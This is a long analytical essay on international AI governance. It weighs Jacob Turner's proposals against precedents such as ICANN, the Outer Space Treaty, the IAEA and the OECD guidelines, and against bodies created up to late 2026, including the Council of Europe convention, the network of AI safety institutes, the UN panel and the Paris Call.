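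ICANN has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee chooses eight of them, three bodies that deal with names and addresses choose six, representatives of ordinary users choose one, and the chief executive holds the remaining seat. Governments have no vote on the board but advise it through a committee. Turner proposes a similar mix of officials, companies and technical experts for AI. Chesterman finds this understandable, since the two fields overlap in subject and personnel.

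However, ICANN did not come from an agreement between countries. In the late 1990s the Clinton administration did not want national regulators or a United Nations agency to run the internet's names, so it invited internet specialists to form a corporation, which they did in 1998. The US Commerce Department kept the final say over the root. In *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace*, Froomkin (2000) argued that ICANN was making policy and that its relationship with the department was illegal.

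ICANN was slow to become accountable. Mueller, who took part in the disputes, recalls that it delayed elections for its board, isolated the critics who won seats, and then abolished the elections. Other governments objected to American control for years, including at a UN telecommunications conference in 2012. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance added to the pressure the next year.

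The Obama administration agreed to give up its oversight of ICANN if ICANN first reformed itself. Senator Ted Cruz and his allies said this would hand the internet to Russia and China, but they failed to stop it, and the government's contract with ICANN expired at the end of September 2016. Under the new bylaws, the groups that make up ICANN can act together to remove directors or reject a budget.

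Turner treats ICANN as evidence that countries can accept a global code, but its history is less encouraging. The US government set it up on its own terms and supervised it for eighteen years, and other governments had to deal with a system that already worked.

ICANN also has unusual leverage. A company that wants to run a new domain ending needs a contract with ICANN and a place on its list, and it can lose both by breaking the rules. Even a government that dislikes ICANN gains from using the same list as everyone else. An AI model, by contrast, works without being on any international register, and a country may gain by ignoring common rules while its rivals obey them. Chesterman adds that ICANN's job is mostly technical coordination, and AI needs more than that.

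Judit Bayer, a Hungarian scholar, suggests creating an artificial bottleneck. Many customers use advanced models through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the developer's computers. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) would have an international body license the APIs of high-risk models and withdraw the licences of developers that broke its rules. ICANN could help by creating a special web address ending, .aiapi, for licensed connections.

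Bayer concedes that developers could get round this with unregistered or cloned APIs, or by running a model in a closed system. A downloaded model needs no connection to its developer. Advanced computer chips are a more natural bottleneck because so few companies can make them, and the United States already restricts their export. But the governments that control the supply use it against their rivals, which makes it a poor basis for an institution that everyone is supposed to trust.

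### The Outer Space Treaty

Turner is more hopeful about space law because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Outer Space Treaty at the height of the Cold War. Michael Cross, who reviewed *Robot Rules* for the Law Society Gazette, dates the treaty to 1966, when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text. Governments signed it on 27 January 1967 and it took effect on 10 October that year, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025).

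The treaty has only seventeen articles. Countries may not put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim the Moon as territory, and they are responsible for what their companies do in space. Turner told his audience that no country may colonise the Moon or Mars. This slightly overstates the rule, since a country can build a base there if it does not claim the land.

The superpowers gave up little by signing the treaty. Neither had landed anyone on the Moon, and each had reason to fear that the other would claim it. Ground-based missiles were a more practical way to deliver warheads than bombs in orbit, and the treaty did not ban spy satellites.

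Later agreements filled in the details, starting with one in 1968 on the rescue of astronauts. A 1972 convention made a country that launches an object liable for any damage it does on the ground, even without fault, and another in 1975 required countries to register what they launch. Broad principles can make later agreements easier, but they do not guarantee them. A 1979 agreement on the Moon, which covered how to share its resources, failed to win over any of the leading space powers.

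Turner credits the Outer Space Treaty with making the International Space Station possible and with keeping satellites from colliding. He is fair about the station, whose partners based their own agreement on the treaty. He gives the treaty too much credit for preventing collisions, because satellite operators rely on the International Telecommunication Union for radio frequencies and many orbital positions. The union began reserving frequencies for space in 1963, before the treaty.

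Cross is less sure that this offers any lessons for AI. He writes that the superpowers had their own reasons for presenting space exploration as peaceful science, and meanwhile carried out secret research in "blatant breach of the treaty's lofty principles".

The record partly supports him, because the specific ban on stationing nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted better than the general commitment to peace. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that could send a nuclear warhead part of the way round the Earth, but the United States did not treat this as a violation because the warhead would not complete an orbit. In 1975 the Soviet Union fired a cannon from a space station, which was also legal. No country is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, although in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing one to attack satellites.

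Cross's point about motives weakens Turner's case less, because Turner expects countries to act partly out of self-interest. But the interests in AI differ from those in space when the 1967 treaty was signed. Two governments then carried out nearly all spaceflight and nobody was making money on the Moon, whereas AI developers are numerous, mostly private and already earning a great deal. A rocket launch is also easy to detect from abroad, while a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one doing something harmless.

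Chesterman raises a similar doubt about *AI Needs You*, a 2024 book in which Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, also draws on space and ICANN. He objects to her description of AI as a "blank sheet", since existing law has always applied to both AI and space. The same objection applies to Turner's point about timing. The treaty's clause on companies, which requires governments to authorise and supervise private activity in space, may be the part that best suits AI. An AI treaty could require governments to do the same for AI developers and leave each country to decide how.

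### Turner's legal toolkit

At Queen's Law, Turner said that international law offers options other than binding rules or no rules. One of the tools in his book is subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made by the lowest level of government that can make them well. Under that principle, an international body might define a serious AI incident, while each country decides how its hospitals use AI.

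Rules can also vary in force, and Turner uses the EU as his example. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result and lets each country choose how to reach it, and a recommendation is not binding.

Countries can also use a model law, a text that international negotiators draft and each country may enact, with or without changes. Turner's example is the UN's model law on commercial arbitration, the process by which companies settle a dispute before a private tribunal instead of a court. Dozens of countries have enacted it since 1985, so a company trading abroad often finds familiar procedures. England borrowed from it but kept its own statute. However, arbitration also has a separate treaty from 1958 that obliges most countries to enforce a tribunal's decisions, and AI has no equivalent.

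New York reworked the RAISE Act to follow California's SB 53 closely but kept its own 72-hour deadline. Copying the text means developers have fewer new definitions to learn, but they still have to track two different deadlines.

Turner also proposes an International Academy for AI Law and Regulation to develop expertise and spread it among countries. Cross thinks the academy is more realistic than a treaty, and he is probably right, since governments could set it up without giving up any power. The academy would also meet a need. Chesterman and Hall (2026) say in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that most countries cannot meaningfully regulate the most advanced AI, and that many will import rules they had no part in writing.

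### Sanctions for countries and complaints against companies

An academy cannot enforce rules, so Turner proposes coordination with national regulators, monitoring and inspections, and sanctions for those that break them. His two case studies are the EU's sanctions on its own member states and the guidelines for multinational companies from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

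The EU can act against a member state in two main ways. If a country breaks EU law, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can fine the country if it ignores the judgment. In 2024 the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for failing to follow an earlier ruling on asylum. The Commission can deduct unpaid fines from a country's EU funds.

EU governments can suspend a member country's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the EU's basic values, but only after all the other governments agree that the breach exists. The EU opened this procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. The two countries promised to protect each other, and neither lost its vote.

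In the EU, a court that can impose fines has proved more useful than a penalty that needs unanimity, and an AI body could learn from that. But the EU's fines work because its members accept the court and want EU funds. An international AI body would start without an accepted court or funds that its members want, and it could hardly fine the United States or China.

The OECD guidelines deal with companies directly. They date from 1976 and cover subjects such as human rights, bribery and the environment. Companies have no legal duty to follow them. But each participating government must run an office, called a national contact point, that hears complaints from anyone with a legitimate interest. The office decides whether a complaint deserves attention, offers to mediate, and publishes a statement at the end.

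Campaigners tried this in 2013 against the British company Gamma International, alleging that Bahrain had used Gamma's surveillance software against activists. The British contact point could not confirm that Gamma had supplied the software, but criticised the company for failing to meet the human rights standards in the guidelines. It had no power to demand documents or impose a penalty. A similar scheme for AI would be quick to set up and might embarrass a company that cared about its reputation, but it would not reveal what a developer wanted to hide.

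### A nuclear-style agency or an informal forum

Turner commented on an early version of Chesterman's 2021 paper, which proposes something stronger, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA rests on a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and accept checks that they are not building bombs. Under Chesterman's proposal, countries with advanced AI would likewise share its benefits, and others would accept limits on dangerous uses.

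Chesterman would keep the agency's powers narrow because he thinks comprehensive global regulation of AI would be unrealistic and probably undesirable. The agency would enforce a few "red lines" against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, systems that nobody can control or contain, and systems that nobody can trace to a responsible owner, operator or manufacturer. It would also develop safety standards, collect information about rogue systems, and receive warnings of emergencies. Governments accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents only after the Soviet Union initially kept quiet about Chernobyl in 1986, and Chesterman expects the first real AI emergency to have a similar effect.

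Chesterman has since acknowledged weaknesses in the comparison. Nuclear technology depends on particular materials that only some countries have, and atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, whereas AI weapons may be inexpensive and easy to hide. In 2025 Chesterman wrote that there was no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, considers a global regulatory authority for AI unwise and unlikely to work. It also calls bans and pauses futile, because many countries would never agree to stop developing AI while their adversaries advanced. It prefers continuous communication between governments, developers and professional bodies.

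Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, an American computer scientist, propose a much more modest start than Turner does. They first proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in 2018. Like Turner, they think institutions should ideally come before rules. A later version of their proposal, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020), describes an informal body, based in a neutral country, that would bring governments together with companies and researchers. It would issue non-binding guidelines and standards, and an existing organisation could take on this role instead.

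They reach this design by weighing what governments gain and lose from formal commitments. They accept that AI is the kind of problem that suits binding rules and strong oversight, because cheating is tempting and hard to detect. But governments guard their military secrets, disagree about what to regulate and cannot predict where the technology is going. An informal body would let governments learn and build trust before they committed themselves. Their model is world trade, where a loose agreement that took effect in 1948 grew into the World Trade Organization, with binding rulings on disputes.

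That took 47 years, until 1995, and there may not be that much time for AI. Chesterman objects that such proposals lack the force and worldwide reach the problem demands. But a shared form and one set of definitions would remove much of the burden of incident reporting, and governments could agree on those without inspectors. The objection is stronger for uncontrollable systems, because a single country or company that ignored the guidelines could endanger everyone else.

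The two designs have since moved closer together. In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall still called for an international agency, but it would not license every model and could begin without a universal treaty. Willing countries would start it with scientists, civil society groups and responsible companies, and the United States and China could join later.

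## International AI bodies created since the book

Turner wanted an international system to make rules, offer model texts, train officials, monitor compliance, carry out inspections and impose sanctions. Since his book appeared, governments have founded several international bodies for AI and issued many declarations. Most of this work deals with research, advice and ways of testing AI models. No international body can yet inspect an AI developer or punish a country for lax rules.

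### From a French and Canadian panel to the OECD

At Queen's Law in January 2019, Turner discussed the newest project of this kind, an international panel on AI that France and Canada had just announced. It would study subjects ranging from scientific advances to human rights and cultural diversity. Turner thought everyone could agree that these were important, but that nobody knew what the panel would do about them, or whether it would replace existing bodies or duplicate their work. He called this typical of a time when governments were gathering experts and making announcements but had produced few rules. He said the panel might eventually produce some.

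The founders modeled their panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The United States at first declined to join, partly because its officials thought the new panel would duplicate the OECD's work. It joined in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China. The panel started work that June as the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD. Its founding members were the EU and fourteen countries, not including China.

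The Partnership's experts wrote non-binding reports on topics such as data governance and the future of work. In July 2024 its members agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI programme, which suggested that the American objection about duplication had been fair. The combined group kept the Partnership's name and had 44 member countries.

The OECD has done more of what Turner wanted. In 2023 it revised its definition of an AI system, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both use almost the same wording. The definition has therefore worked roughly as a model text should, and it addresses the problem of definition that Turner thought lawmakers skipped. It is broader than his own definition, since it can include expert systems. The OECD also publishes reports in which developers describe how they follow a voluntary code that the G7 agreed in 2023. This is a mild form of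 monitoring, since the companies write the answers themselves and no inspector checks them.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments that had set up AI safety institutes agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link them, and the resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network's *Mission Statement* set out the technical purpose of aligning members' research, testing and guidance.

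The network has no legal powers, and neither do most of its members, though the EU's AI Office does. A study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Whittaker summarises in *AI Safety Institutes*, reports that some critics thought the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, were too close to industry to be impartial.

Joint testing is the most practical thing the network does. In its first exercise, in 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its abilities in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This is a problem for countries without their own laboratories, which may want to rely on another country's tests. If Britain and Japan get different scores for the same model, officials in Kenya cannot tell whether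 the model is unreliable or the testers worded their questions differently. Later exercises covered ten languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

Anyone can download Llama 3.1, so the testers did not need Meta's cooperation. They would need the developer's agreement to examine a model stored on its own computers, where most American companies keep their best models. Joint testing therefore falls far short of the inspections Turner had in mind, though inspectors would need the same methods.

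In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names that year.

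The change was smaller than it looked, since the founding statement was already mostly about testing and research. The network has since published a list of practices for automated evaluations that its members agree on, along with questions they have not settled, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. But measurement is a narrower goal than safety, because scientists can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without any of their governments deciding how much of it to allow.

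### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the closest thing to a binding AI treaty. It opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. Signing mostly expresses an intention, and a country is not bound until it ratifies.

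France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately from the EU, so the Council of Europe is right to count every G7 country among the signatories only if the EU's signature counts for those three.

The convention is not yet in force. The text adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) requires five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's member states. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three of the fifteen member states that have signed. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If all four ratified in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

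Governments that ratify the treaty must apply principles such as transparency, accountability and respect for human dignity to AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf. For other private-sector AI, each government must "address risks and impacts", but can choose how, and must declare its choice. Norway has said it will apply the principles directly to companies. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", a phrase that leaves its approach unclear.

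The treaty also has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption, which is a little harsh because governments must still respect international law, including human rights, when they rely on it. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

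Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares the treaty's published drafts and finds that the level of protection fell during the negotiations, partly because the drafters decided to regulate companies only indirectly. The drafting group met in private, and the official records do not show what each government wanted. A 2020 feasibility study had set out the advantages of a treaty of broad principles: detailed duties might be premature, governments would more readily accept general ones, and rigid rules might hold back innovation.

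Stoyanova thinks duties can be worded generally without being weak. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI principles could influence its judgments. This route is promising because the court already exists and its rulings bind governments, but the court has no authority over the United States or China.

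The treaty's own enforcement is light, with no inspectors or fines. Each party must report within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done. The parties meet to discuss problems and make recommendations, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

One article, which is much closer to Turner's thinking, requires every party to have at least one body that oversees compliance, works independently and impartially, and has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". Turner asked for nearly the same qualities in a national regulator. A government could meet the requirement by naming existing bodies, but it would then have to show that they met these criteria.

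### The United Nations and the Paris Call

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles the one France and Canada first planned. It summarises research for every country but does not tell governments what to do. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

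UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

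A year is very short for a treaty. The Council of Europe first decided to look into one in May 2019, and the signing in Vilnius came more than five years later. In 2023 Guterres called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. But the day after his Barbados speech, he was still asking the Security Council for negotiations to begin, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. A non-binding text within a year is more plausible.

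To support training, participants at the Barbados summit also proposed regional pools of computer chips that poorer countries could share, and asked governments, companies and foundations to pay for more AI expertise in those countries. These measures would serve some of the purpose of Turner's academy if they were funded.

Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, President Macron had hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The next day, the Dutch government's list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom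 but left out one company, Sakana AI of Japan.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign Macron's Paris Call. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

Some of the promises are useful. Developers agreed to include mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use, a stage that British law barely covers. Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels.

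But the declaration sets no deadlines, and developers must support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It also sets no shared risk limits, so the signatories have not agreed when a model would be too dangerous to release. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment has no effect in a country without such standards. Britain signed, and its business secretary rejected compulsory testing within four weeks.

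| Function Turner wanted | Closest equivalent in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Council of Europe convention | Not in force |
| Offering model texts | OECD definition of AI | Defines AI but sets no duties |
| Training officials | The institutes' shared testing methods | Only ten members, mostly rich |
| Monitoring | OECD reports on the G7 code | Companies report on themselves |
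| Inspecting | Joint tests by the institutes | No right of access to models |
| Imposing sanctions | None | |

### China, the United States and the blank slate

In 2019 Turner said he would choose China if he had to pick one place to watch. He thought the United States was leaving room for China to shape international rules. In two reports published in late 2016, the Obama administration had said it wanted America to lead on developing and regulating AI. By Turner's account, the Trump administration dropped the idea, and in November 2018 the head of the federal communications regulator said that Washington would wait and see.

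Turner was largely right about China's ambitions. China introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. It also launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, in 2025. But it has pursued these ambitions mainly at the UN and through its own projects. It does not belong to the institutes' network and has not signed the Council of Europe's convention. It could not easily join the convention now, because countries that did not help negotiate it can join only after it takes effect, and only with an invitation that every party accepts.

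His prediction about the United States has held up less evenly. Even the first Trump administration backed the OECD's AI principles and joined the Global Partnership. The Biden administration then hosted the institutes' first meeting and signed the convention. American policy clearly fit Turner's description only in Trump's second term. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. A year later, Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mostly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). However, the United States remains in the institutes' network and so still helps write the testing methods.

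The blank slate that Turner saw in 2019 is mostly gone. The EU, China and several American states now have AI laws, companies have spent money complying with them, and officials have reasons to defend them. The rules still have some gaps around what developers do with a model inside their own laboratories. If governments want to follow Turner's advice about timing, those gaps are probably the best remaining area in which to apply it.

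### A first stage, or as far as it goes?

On one reading, AI is following the path Turner saw in space law, from broad principles to detailed rules. In 1963, before the Outer Space Treaty, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on space, and much of it ended up in the treaty. The Paris Call could become a similar draft for AI. Its list of countries grew by half in a day, and the institutes' methods and the OECD's definition would save treaty negotiators a good deal of work.

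The AI convention compares less well with the Outer Space Treaty on speed. Both needed five ratifications. The Outer Space Treaty's five had to include the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and it had them in under nine months. After more than two years, the AI convention had one. The treaty that Turner treats as the first stage in space already bound the two main rivals, and AI does not yet have a treaty that does this.

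The other reading is that rivalry keeps states from agreeing to binding rules, because a government that accepts inspections may fall behind one that cheats. The American vote at the UN and both powers' absence from the Paris Call fit this reading.

Competition over AI does not explain the slow ratification of the convention. Defence and national security are exempt, so a country would give up no military advantage by ratifying. Norway, Switzerland and Iceland had not ratified either, although they are not major competitors for AI supremacy. Slow domestic procedures and a lack of urgency are more likely reasons. Binding rules have been slow to come even among friendly countries.

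The space treaty showed that rivals can still reach agreements. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed, without a binding text, that humans rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side gains from the other's restraint, and neither has to open its laboratories to inspectors. That suggests narrow agreements on shared dangers are more likely than the general system Turner proposed. *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so this effort would be a harder test than the Paris Call.
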